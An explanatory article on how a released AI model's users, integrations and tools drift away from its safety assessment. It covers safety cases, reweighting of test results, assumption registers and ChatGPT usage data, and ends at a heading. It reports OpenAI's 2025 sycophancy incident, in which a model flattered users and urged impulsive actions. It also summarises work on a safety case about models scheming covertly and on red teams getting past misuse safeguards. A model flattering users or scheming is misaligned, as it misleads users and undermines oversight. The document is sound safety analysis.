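# How a released AI model's users, integrations and tools move away from its safety assessment

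## What a safety assessment assumes about how a model will be used

A safety assessment is the tests and reasoning a developer uses to conclude that an AI model is safe enough to release in a particular way, for example to adults with an account, through a chat window, with a filter on certain topics. After release, that setting keeps changing as new people start using the model, other companies build it into their products, and someone connects it to a mailbox or a payment system. The tests and reasoning may then no longer support the developer's conclusion, even if the model's weights (the numbers set in training that govern how it responds to an input) have not changed.

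A released model's deployment context consists of its users, the products that contain it, and the tools and permissions it has. Context drift is a change in that context after the safety assessment, whether or not the model itself has changed.

### The stated use and setting

Engineers in other fields have long presented such conclusions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Offshore oil and the railways followed after accidents of their own. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) includes the setting in its definition, which describes a system as safe "for a given application in a given environment".

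Kelly (2003) wrote in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that "context-free safety is impossible to argue," and suggested trying to argue that a house brick is safe. A brick is harmless in a wall but may kill someone if it falls from a scaffold, and no test of the brick alone can distinguish the two cases. Kelly therefore wants a safety case to state which version of the system it covers, where that system ends and other equipment begins, how long the argument should hold, and what it leaves out, such as sabotage.

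A developer can test a model and decide to release it without writing down how the test results support that decision. Kelly found the same fault in industrial safety files, where hundreds of pages of analysis left the reader to guess at the reasoning. When the reasoning is unwritten, the assumed conditions tend to be unwritten too, so nobody is likely to notice when one of them no longer holds.

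Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, apply the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. They take the setting to be mainly who can access the model and how. They ask the developer to list in advance which changes the argument still covers and which require an updated one, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also addresses. Their worked sketch includes conditions that can't be determined from the model's weights. Anyone with a free online account can reach the model through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). An AI monitor flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of staff. The argument allows for a year's expected gains from better prompting and better scaffolding (the software that surrounds a model and organises its work), and the developer must prepare a new case once the gains exceed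 that allowance.

Use of a general-purpose model can drift outside what was tested even when its stated setting is "anyone, for almost anything", because a wide scope is easier to declare than to test. Buhl and colleagues concede that assessing every risk scenario of an open-ended release one by one is virtually impossible. The tests cover only some users and some tasks, and the choice reflects what the developer expected at launch. Habli and colleagues add that work on safety cases for these models mostly examines capabilities apart from any particular deployment. In their view, even a model that could help a novice develop a biological threat does harm only where somebody has the intent and the materials.

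How much a safety assessment depends on the model's setting varies with the kind of argument the developer makes. If a developer could show that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm in any setting, with or without supervision, that conclusion would still apply when the model's use changed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reuse a published case that appeared to make this kind of argument. In that case, Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. A team of four spent twelve weeks playing the experts and the decision-maker at an invented robotics firm that wanted a coding assistant based on the model.

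The argument did not carry over. It covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. The reviewers took the "severe harm" it ruled out to begin above $1 billion, while the robotics firm wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. Several objections to the argument were also unresolved, including some that Google DeepMind's researchers had raised themselves. Barrett and colleagues conclude that "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment." The firm is fictional and one of the team had led an earlier review of Google's case, so the trial shows where such an argument fails but not how often real customers run into the problem. The team proposes that developers ship models with explicit assumptions of use, as makers of safety components for cars and railways already do. It also expects that developers will no longer be able to argue that their most capable models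 are unable to cause severe harm. They would then have to rely on arguments about safeguards such as filters and human approval, which inherently depend on the setting.

### Changes to the model and changes around it

A developer can invalidate its own assessment by retraining the model, fine-tuning it on new data, or giving it a new system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). A new system prompt doesn't alter the weights, but it counts as a change to the model because the developer tested the model with the old prompt. Context drift, by contrast, can happen without the developer doing anything. Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction, classing fine-tuning after release as a change to the system and wider access as a change to the deployment context.

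A shift in who uses a product is harder to notice than a retraining of the model. The developer decides when to retrain, gives the new model a version number and can schedule tests for it, but a shift in users may happen without anyone deciding on it and without a clear date.

A safety assessment can stop holding even when the model's weights are unchanged, because the setting in which the model is used can change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts today's frozen models with future ones that go on learning in use, and treats an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update. This is right about the weights, but as a claim about safety it also assumes that the setting has not changed. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists wider access to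 tools alongside retraining among the changes that invalidate static evidence. According to *Context Scaling* (2026), material that accumulates outside the weights, such as saved memories or hostile text in a tool's output, can alter what a model refuses to do after it has passed its safety evaluation.

Context drift comes from new users, new products or new tools. For example, a chatbot that its developer tested with adults in mind might become popular with fourteen-year-olds. A toy maker might license the model behind a general assistant and put it into a talking bear. Building a model into another product like this is called an integration, and the toy maker is a downstream developer. An office assistant that could only draft text might gain access to its user's mailbox and be able to send what it drafts.

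The mailbox is a tool, a function that a model can call to read or change something outside itself. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over several steps using tools. A permission determines what an agent may do with a tool and whether a person must approve each action; the office assistant might read mail freely but send it only after the user clicks a button. Models are often linked to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. In the robotics trial, Barrett and colleagues defined the system to include the model, its scaffold and its permissions. Under that definition, a firm that widens an agent's permissions has changed the system it vouched for.

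### How risk can rise while the model stays the same

Sort a model's conversations into groups, for instance by the age of the user. Call each group's share of all conversations *s*, and its harm rate *h*, the number of harmful outcomes per million conversations within the group. The overall harm rate *R* is the sum, over all groups, of share times harm rate:

R = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ

Take two groups with invented harm rates of 1 and 20 per million, and let the second group's share grow from 1% to 5%.

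| Group | Harm rate per million | Share at launch | Adds to R | Share later | Adds to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Second | 20 | 1% | 0.20 | 5% | 1.00 |
| All | | 100% | 1.19 | 100% | 1.95 |

The overall rate rises 64%, from 1.19 to 1.95 per million, although the model treats each group as it did before. Each percentage point that shifts from the first group to the second adds 0.19, which is the gap between their harm rates (19) times 0.01. If the two groups had the same harm rate, changes in the mix of users would not matter. A developer who reran the launch tests every month with the launch mix of users would get about 1.19 each time and miss the increase.

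Because *R* is a rate, the expected number of harmful outcomes also depends on traffic. If traffic doubles from 100 million to 200 million conversations while the mix shifts, that number rises from 119 to 390.

### What old test results can still tell

In this example the developer can correct its figure without running a single new test. It has both harm rates from launch and needs only the new shares. Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its outcome does not, a definition that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to Shimodaira in 2000. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, state the condition formally. With X for the situation and Y for the outcome, it reads:

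p_old(Y | X) = p_new(Y | X)

In the example, this means each group keeps its own harm rate. The usual correction, importance weighting, weights each old test case by the ratio p_new(X) / p_old(X), which measures how much more common that kind of case has become. A conversation from the second group gets a weight of 5% / 1% = 5, and one from the first gets 95% / 99%, or about 0.96. The weighted average is again 1.95.

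The method cannot weight a kind of situation that never occurred in the old tests, because p_old(X) is zero and the ratio is undefined. Johansson and colleagues therefore require the old data to overlap with the new, meaning that every situation that can arise now must have had at least some minimum probability in the old data. Chen, Goel and colleagues point out in *Mandoline* (2021) that if someone reweights without this overlap, the missing cases never enter the sum.

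Suppose the talking bear brings in small children as a third group, who account for 2% of conversations, while the second group stays at 5% and the first falls to 93%. The overall harm rate per million conversations is now 0.93 + 1.00 + 0.02h₃, where h₃ is the children's rate. Reweighting the launch test results gives only the first two terms, which total 1.93, slightly less than the rate before the children arrived. The true figure is 1.95 if the children's rate is 1 per million and 11.93 if it is 500, and the launch tests give no reason to prefer either. The developer can count its users again and reweight when only the proportions of tested situations have changed, but it has to run new tests when a situation is new.

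Some differences between old and new data don't affect how well a model performs. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the two sets of data don't overlap on a feature unrelated to the model's errors. Standard methods, which reweight the old data to estimate performance on the new, fail in this case, but the estimate works once that feature is dropped. Their method therefore asks people who know the application to name the features on which they expect a relevant shift, and reweights on those alone. On text and image tasks, its estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of standard methods, though people may leave out a feature that matters. Deciding whether a new product creates an untested situation is thus partly a judgement about which differences matter. A new colour for the chat window surely does not, while a toy bear that talks to a child with no adult in the room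 very probably does.

New tools nearly always create situations that the launch tests did not cover. At launch, the request "tell my landlord I am moving out" produced a draft, but with a mailbox attached it may produce a sent message. Reweighting the launch results cannot correct for this, whether or not the input X is defined to include the mailbox. If X is the request alone, the same X now leads to a different outcome Y, so the condition for covariate shift fails. If X includes the mailbox, the launch tests contain no such X.

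Even for groups that the developer did test, a reweighted estimate can be poor. A launch test of one million conversations in the launch proportions would include only 10,000 from the second group. At 20 harmful outcomes per million, the expected number among them is 0.2. Most such tests would find none, and multiplying that zero by a weight of 5 would still give zero. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this instability in small samples and a common remedy, which is to raise each weight to a power between zero and one. This steadies the estimate but weakens the correction, a serious drawback for safety work. With a power of one half, the weight of 5 shrinks to about 2.2 and the estimate in the example comes to roughly 1.4 per million, which misses most of the rise to 1.95.

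The assumption that each group's harm rate stays the same may also be wrong. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested the corresponding assumption in social science, using 680 studies from 65 sites where laboratories had repeated the same experiments as exactly as they could. They took the result at one site, adjusted it for recorded differences in characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology, and predicted a range for the result at another. The true result fell outside that range too often, so unrecorded differences also affected the results. They could often use the size of the recorded differences to bound the unrecorded ones. But they limit this finding to studies whose organisers try to keep conditions alike, and say it may fail when, for example, a study switches from recruiting students to recruiting middle-aged people. A product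 launch aimed at a new audience looks much more like that switch than like a careful replication. Teenagers who start using a chatbot in its second year may use it quite differently from the few the developer tested at launch, so a reweighted figure for them is at best a first estimate.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of how the rules of a deployment affect the safety of groups of AI agents, transfers only its test procedure to new deployments, not its numerical results. The operator reruns the procedure with its own agents in its own trial environment, and again after any change to the resources, the model, the prompt or the rules.

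## Recording the assumed conditions so that a change can be noticed

A developer can repeat its tests at the right time only if someone knows which conditions the first tests relied on and monitors them. An assumption register lists those conditions, with a measure, a limit, a data source and an owner for each. Safety engineers already keep a similar record of dangers, called a hazard log. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how firms link this log to a tracking system that assigns someone to act on each unacceptable hazard. An assumption register works the same way, but its entries are conditions that must stay true.

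The developer of a hypothetical office assistant assessed it for adult staff who type a question and read the answer. It summarises text that they paste into the chat and drafts their letters, but it can't send, delete or buy anything. The developer sells it only as a standalone product. These conditions fit in a paragraph because the product is small, and the published record for the largest models is much vaguer.

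### What a published safety case left out

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on the Gemini 2.5 safety case, which Barrett and colleagues later tried to reuse for their fictional robotics firm. The reviewers praised the safety case as more explicit about its argument than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, but they had much more trouble finding out which assumptions about the model's use it relied on.

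| Condition | What Google DeepMind published | What the reviewers could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The case covers "internal deployment" | Which teams, for what purposes, and whether this means all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees |
| System and tools | A claim about an "AI model" | Whether the model includes its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails |
| Oversight | A comparison with the oversight of human employees | Which mechanisms apply to which use of the model |
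| Duration | If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models built before the next regular test pose no greater danger | What observed behaviour would make the case invalid |

The missing description of tools weakens the argument itself. Google DeepMind had claimed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers answered with two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change got onto a privileged route and the ordinary checks failed to stop it. An argument that relies on a model's lack of stealth therefore also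 relies on an unwritten condition about which systems the model can reach.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. The company may have better records internally, but a customer or regulator with only the published case could not tell which new users or tools would take the model outside what the case covers.

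Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, allows for updates to safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends this but calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Without a threshold set in advance, the decision to update depends on who reads the monitoring reports and how much time they have.

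### Context and assumptions in safety-case notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws a safety argument as boxes and arrows. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club in England, defines the elements. A goal is a claim, a solution points to evidence, and a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one. Context and assumption elements describe the setting in which the argument holds.

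One of the standard's examples is a factory press. The top goal is the claim that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a named plant, and three context boxes beside it refer to the design of the press, its operation and the plant. If the owner moves the press to another plant, the claim no longer covers it.

Context boxes can make such a move hard to notice because their meaning is ambiguous. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) found that the definitions then in force allowed at least three readings. An author who attaches a context box to a claim may be asserting that the system in use matches the description, identifying which system the argument is about, or telling the reader where to look up details. Only the first reading makes the box a statement that can turn out to be false. Suppose the office assistant's developer writes "adult staff" in a context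 box, and a customer then gives accounts to its sixteen-year-old apprentices. If the box asserts who the users are, one of the argument's premises is now false. If it only identifies whom the argument is about, the argument is still as sound as before but doesn't cover the apprentices.

In the 2021 standard, context defines or constrains the scope of a claim, which narrows the choice somewhat. A condition that has to hold should be recorded as an assumption, the element for assertions about the system, its users or its environment on which the reasoning depends. Graydon reproduces an example from the standard in which "System has no common mode failures" (no single cause can disable several parts at once) is wrongly recorded as context instead of an assumption. An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim.

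The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group defines an assumption in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Its box contains an identifier and a sentence. Writing "all users are adults" there at least lets a reviewer object, but the notation doesn't require anyone to check whether it is true.

An argument about an insulin pump, published by Hawkins and colleagues and discussed by Graydon, includes the kind of check that is missing. If patients altered the pump, the design documents would no longer describe the device in use. According to the argument, this is unlikely to happen unnoticed, because there are no reports of patients tampering and consistency checks inside the pump would very probably reveal it. For the office assistant, the equivalents would be customer reports and a check on new accounts.

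Feakins and colleagues drew up a GSN template for frontier AI, with a slot in the top claim for the "operational context". One of their sample entries is public release through an API. That entry would remain true even if the users, products and tools all changed, so a developer would have to break it down into conditions that could stop being true.

### Borrowing from automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles face a similar problem and have done more to quantify it. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, for example on motorways, in daylight and dry weather, below a certain speed. Outside those conditions, the vehicle must hand control to a person or stop safely.

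The idea has spread to other safety-critical systems that use AI. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes guidance that an applicant for approval should define "metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to guarantee that design assumptions hold." Those four items, plus a data source and an owner, would serve as the column headings of an assumption register.

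UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, ties such measurements to the safety case through safety performance indicators. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that each indicator belongs to one specific claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. Some indicators give early warning, such as a count of perception faults, while others, such as incident rates, reveal a problem only after outcomes have accumulated. A developer needs both kinds, because an early indicator may measure the wrong thing. Measurements within the threshold are less conclusive. In a safety case without numerical confidence levels, they support the claim only indirectly, through periodic expert reviews.

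A general-purpose model can't detect most of the conditions that matter, which is the main reason the comparison with vehicles fails. A car has cameras, a speedometer and a map, so it can often detect that it is leaving its domain, and it can pull over in heavy snow. A language model receives text, and a request such as "Summarise this chapter for me" doesn't reveal whether the writer is fifteen or fifty, or whether the request came through the developer's own website or a toy. A chatbot usually goes on answering even when its users aren't the ones its assessment assumed.

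Engineers can also list most of the roads and weather a car will meet, but nobody can do the same for the tasks people bring to a general-purpose model. Few car owners install new controls, whereas an office manager might connect an assistant to a payment system in an afternoon. The evidence for a model's register therefore has to come mostly from outside the model, in account records, contracts and tool settings, and the list of conditions will never be complete.

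*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* derives an operating domain from recorded data and scores how well that data supports a new condition. A low score does not establish that the condition is dangerous, and somebody still has to decide what level of safety is acceptable. Similarly, an office assistant with too many minors among its users is outside the conditions its developer assessed, but new tests are needed to show whether it harms them.

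### Building the register

To build a register, the developer takes each claim in its safety assessment and asks what could change around the model to make that claim fail. Asking separately about users, products, tools and human oversight helps, because asking about "the setting" as a whole tends to produce only general answers.

The office assistant's assessment makes three claims:

- Harmful conversations stay at or below 1.2 per million.
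- Anyone who gets a harmful answer can report it to the developer.
- A wrong answer does no damage until a person acts on it.

The claim about harmful conversations depends on the users, because the developer tested the assistant with adults in mind. Reporting depends on the product, because the report button is part of the developer's own chat window and another company might leave it out. The claim about wrong answers depends on tools and oversight, because it assumes that the assistant cannot send letters and that the user reads each draft before it is sent.

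The developer turns these dependencies into three rows:

| Condition | Measure | Limit | Data source | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few minors among the users | Share of active users under 18 | Under 1% | Ages in customers' staff records | Monthly | Head of product |
| No third-party products | Number of outside products that use the assistant | 0 | Contracts and API logs | Monthly | Head of partnerships |
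| No tools that change anything | Number of connected tools that can write, send, delete or pay | 0 | Tool settings | Daily | Head of security |

A limit of zero needs little explanation, but a limit of 1% has to come from somewhere. Here it comes from the sum of shares and harm rates used earlier. Let *s* be the share of minors, h_A the harm rate for adults, h_M the rate for minors, and R_max the highest overall rate the developer accepts. The first claim holds as long as

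(1 − s)h_A + s·h_M ≤ R_max

If minors have the higher harm rate, this gives

s ≤ (R_max − h_A) / (h_M − h_A)

With harm rates of 1 per million for adults and 20 per million for minors, and an overall ceiling of 1.2 per million, the largest acceptable share of minors is 0.2 / 19, or about 1.05%. The developer rounds this down to 1%.

The least certain figure is the 20, which is a guess because the developer never tested the assistant with minors. If the true rate is 100, the largest acceptable share of minors falls to about 0.2%, and a share of 1% would bring the overall rate to 1.99 per million. The register should therefore record how the developer arrived at each limit, so that someone revises the limit when there is a better estimate of h_M. Because the formula averages over all users, the overall rate can also stay within the limit however high the harm rate for minors is, if the group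 is small enough. A developer that expects any minors may therefore want a separate claim about their safety.

The owner also needs time to act before the limit is reached. Suppose the share of minors is growing by 0.2 percentage points a month. The latest monthly figure may be a month old, and agreeing restrictions with customers and putting them in place takes another month. The share could rise by 0.4 points by then, so the owner has to start when the reported share reaches 0.6% to keep it from passing 1%. In general, the owner has to start when the reported share reaches L − g·d, where L is the limit, g the growth per month and d the total delay in months. This assumes steady growth, but one large school signing up could take the share past both figures in a day.

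The owner should be a named person with the authority to act on the reading. Feakins and colleagues describe a risk owner in safety engineering as the person who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Someone who only compiles the monthly figures can't make that decision.

Even this short register has a gap. The developer tested a text chat with no tools, but the row on tools excludes only those that change something. A web search tool would be allowed, although it could bring hostile text into the conversation, which the tests never covered. The developer was thinking about damage when it wrote the row and overlooked what it had tested. "No tools of any kind" would match the evidence, but it would also flag harmless additions.

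The condition that users read a draft before relying on it has no row because no good data source exists. The time between a draft appearing and the user copying it is a poor substitute, since people leave windows open while they do other things. The condition should still be listed in the register, with "none" under data source, so that a reviewer can see that the third claim depends partly on something nobody checks.

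### Safety cases that update from live measurements

Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for frontier models for relying mostly on tests at release, so that a model counts as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. In other safety-critical industries, the safety case stays in use until the system is decommissioned. Kelly calls a case that nobody opens again "shelf-ware". Several researchers have proposed ways to link AI safety cases to measurements taken during use.

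*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. Before release, a red team (people paid to get past the safeguards) records how long it takes them to get answers to a set of harmful requests. An "uplift model" combines those times with estimates of how long novices would be willing to keep trying, and calculates the expected harm, for instance in deaths per year. It then subtracts the harm expected if the assistant did not exist.

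The red team goes on working after release, using new tricks from social media and black markets, and the estimate changes with its results. The developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the added risk passes a threshold T. Because repairs take time, the safety case looks a month ahead:

upper bound on risk at (t + 1 month) < T

The month is a placeholder for however long a real developer would need. The reasoning is the same as for acting at 0.6% to stay under 1%, except that the bound must also allow for the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether.

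The case specifies a measure, a limit and a deadline, but the measure covers only a narrow part of the deployment context. The case also relies on a separate claim that the assistant adds no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices follow one particular route. Novices are defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If the assistant gained tools, or a well-funded group took an interest in it, that claim could become false without any change in the red team's times. If the method were applied to the office assistant, it might well catch a new way round a filter, but it would miss the apprentices, who aren't trying to misuse anything. Because the developer is hypothetical, the example can't show whether the estimates would track real misuse.

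Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, builds the record into the software that a company uses to assemble and release its models. Each test result becomes a "formal safety assertion", a machine-readable entry with six fields: the property tested, a plain description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field includes a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of the tested file that changes if the file does, so nobody can pass off an old result as a new version's. Other rules cover combined models. For example, if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a cautious rule gives the pair 0.6. Before a release, a program compares the assertions with the company's safety policy and blocks the release if they fall short. Zhao built a prototype and demonstrated the blocking in a case study of a system that looks up documents before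 it answers.

This design works much better for changes to the model than for changes in its users, integrations or tools. When apprentices start using the office assistant, nobody releases a new version and every file keeps its fingerprint, so nothing triggers the program. The context field could in principle hold "minors under 1% of users", but in Zhao's example it holds the network type, the dataset and a software version. To detect context drift, a company would have to give the program user and tool data and run the check on a schedule, even when no release was planned.

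*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for claims, arguments and evidence within a process of continuous evaluation, where live metrics inform the claims. The paper builds on an earlier proposal for "dynamic safety-case management systems" and applies its approach to a system that evaluates tenders for a government. It also points out that when a company builds on somebody else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, and the company's assessment then describes a product that no longer exists. A downstream developer's register therefore needs a row for the model version, because the model is another outside condition that can change.

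Teams working on narrower systems have more practical experience with this. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system called SMIRK, which pairs a GSN safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike those the system was built for. It also covers ACR Assess-AI, which monitors medical-imaging AI across several healthcare facilities. When performance drops or results disagree, clinical administrators can review the cases, and their findings go back into the monitoring.

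Each system does one kind of job, and its operator already has much of the evidence of trouble in the images or readings. The office assistant's developer can count connected tools almost as directly. It can't count minors directly, because an apprentice's request for a summary looks like anyone else's, and the ages in customers' staff records may be missing, wrong or unavailable to the developer.

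## Finding out who is using the model

The office assistant's developer can use staff records to find out how many of its users are under 18. The developer of a public chatbot often has less information, because people can start a conversation from any browser and nobody checks the age they enter. It has to estimate the number from account data, usage logs, surveys and age prediction (software that guesses a user's age group from their behaviour), all of which miss some users and most of which miss minors.

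### Accounts and the people behind them

Account data are the details people enter when they register, plus what the developer records about the account, such as its sign-up date, country and subscription plan. They are cheap to collect and up to date, but an account does not always correspond to one person. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that OpenAI's chatbot had more than 700 million weekly users by the end of July 2025, and they expect this figure to be somewhat higher than the number of people. Someone with two email addresses counts twice, and so may someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in and then clears the browser's cookies. Shared logins cause the opposite error, because an account used by a parent and two children appears in the records as one adult.

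Among adult ChatGPT users who stated their age when they registered, people aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages. OpenAI doesn't ask for gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. About 80% of active users had typically masculine names in the first months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, compared with 48% by June 2025. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. A developer that ran its safety tests mainly in English would have reason to check which languages the new users write in.

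### What people use ChatGPT for

Usage logs record the conversations themselves. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A program removed identifying details, and a language model then assigned each message to a category, reading up to ten earlier messages for context because a request like "10 more" is meaningless on its own. Nobody on the team read any of the text. The researchers checked the model's categories against human ones on a public set of conversations that users had agreed to share. *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, a commentary from the United Nations University, warns that such classifiers still make mistakes, especially with nuanced or multilingual conversations.

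| ChatGPT consumer plans | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 451 million | 2,627 million |
| Messages unrelated to work | 53% | 73% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Expressing views or feelings without asking for anything | just under 8% | about 14% |

Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the fall in work use to people who already had accounts, rather than to new users with different habits. They grouped users by sign-up date and found that non-work use rose within each group. In the earliest group, it closely tracked the overall average. A developer that watched only who was signing up would therefore have missed most of this change. Each group's harm rate could have changed even if the mix of users had not, so an assumption register needs rows for uses as well as users.

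A type of use can also grow without its share of messages changing. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, stayed at roughly 29% of messages while total traffic grew almost sixfold, so the number of these messages also grew almost sixfold.

The study provides very little information about minors. The researchers excluded everyone who had given an age under 18, along with people who used ChatGPT without logging in, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. These exclusions are a sensible way to protect privacy in a study of economic value, but they remove several of the groups that matter most for a safety assessment. For example, OpenAI may have banned some accounts because their owners were misusing the model. The age filter also misses minors who gave a false birth year,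 so some of the messages credited to 18- to 25-year-olds may come from younger people.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, now publish usage data as a series that anyone can download. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that growth in the first quarter spread across age groups, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people use the chatbot more often, and for a broader range of tasks, over time. The newer figures still leave out business and education products, and OpenAI's September 2026 charts by age still cover only users who stated their age.

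### Personal advice and the sycophancy rollback

In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company suspects that several changes combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

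The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests had some coverage of topics such as suicide and health, but they dealt mostly with malicious users rather than people with no intent to misuse the model, such as someone asking whether to leave a marriage.

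OpenAI retrained the model, so context drift alone does not explain this case. But the company says one of its biggest lessons was that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". Such advice had not been a primary focus at the time. Flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop a treatment than to someone who wants a poem improved. The tests had already fallen behind the way people used the product, and the update made this apparent.

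OpenAI gave no figure for the increase, and the usage study can't be used to calculate one. Its category for relationships and personal reflection holds only 1.9% of messages over the whole period, though that is still about 50 million messages a day at mid-2025 traffic. Questions about a career or an illness might fall under practical guidance instead. A 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, but Chatterji and colleagues doubt that result because it came from posts on Reddit, Quora and other websites, where people choose which uses to describe.

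A developer could put "share of conversations that seek personal advice" in its register and measure it with a classifier like the one in the study. This only works for uses that someone has already thought of. To find others, it would help to regularly review a sample of the conversations the classifier labels "other" or "unclear", and to treat growth in those categories as a warning.

### Estimating how many users are in distress

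Some groups of users are defined by their state of mind, which registration forms don't record. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis. OpenAI gave only percentages. The figures in the last column below are rough because they apply those percentages to the 700 million weekly users of July 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week, out of 700 million |
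|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,050,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 490,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,050,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The message figure for suicide is also broader than the user figure, since it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Even so, the share of users in each row is several times the share of messages. Someone in crisis may also ask for recipes and help with a spreadsheet, so counting messages makes the group look smaller than it is.

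OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, having outside mental health experts review the definitions, and running a detection system over real conversations. The company calls this an initial analysis and warns that the numbers may change materially. The main difficulty is counting rare events with an imperfect detector.

Suppose that 1,000 out of a million users are in danger, or 0.1%. A detector finds 800 of them and also flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is 999 people. It has flagged 1,799 users, or 0.18%, which is nearly double the true share, and more than half of them are false alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate by just 0.05 percentage points, to 0.05%, would cut the number of flagged users by more than a quarter, to about 1,300, or 0.13%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it tolerates some false alarms to miss fewer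 people, but its post gives no error rates for the detector, so the true figures could be well above or below the published ones.

The detector also misses people whose signs are faint. In a later post about recognising context, OpenAI wrote that signals can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. The company also says that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. If the share rises from 0.15% to 0.20% in the month OpenAI introduces a new detector, the rise could be due to the users, the detector or both. Running both detectors on the same month's conversations would separate the two effects.

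The estimates still affected OpenAI's testing. The company already tested new models on suicide and self-harm, and it said it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests.

### Asking minors directly

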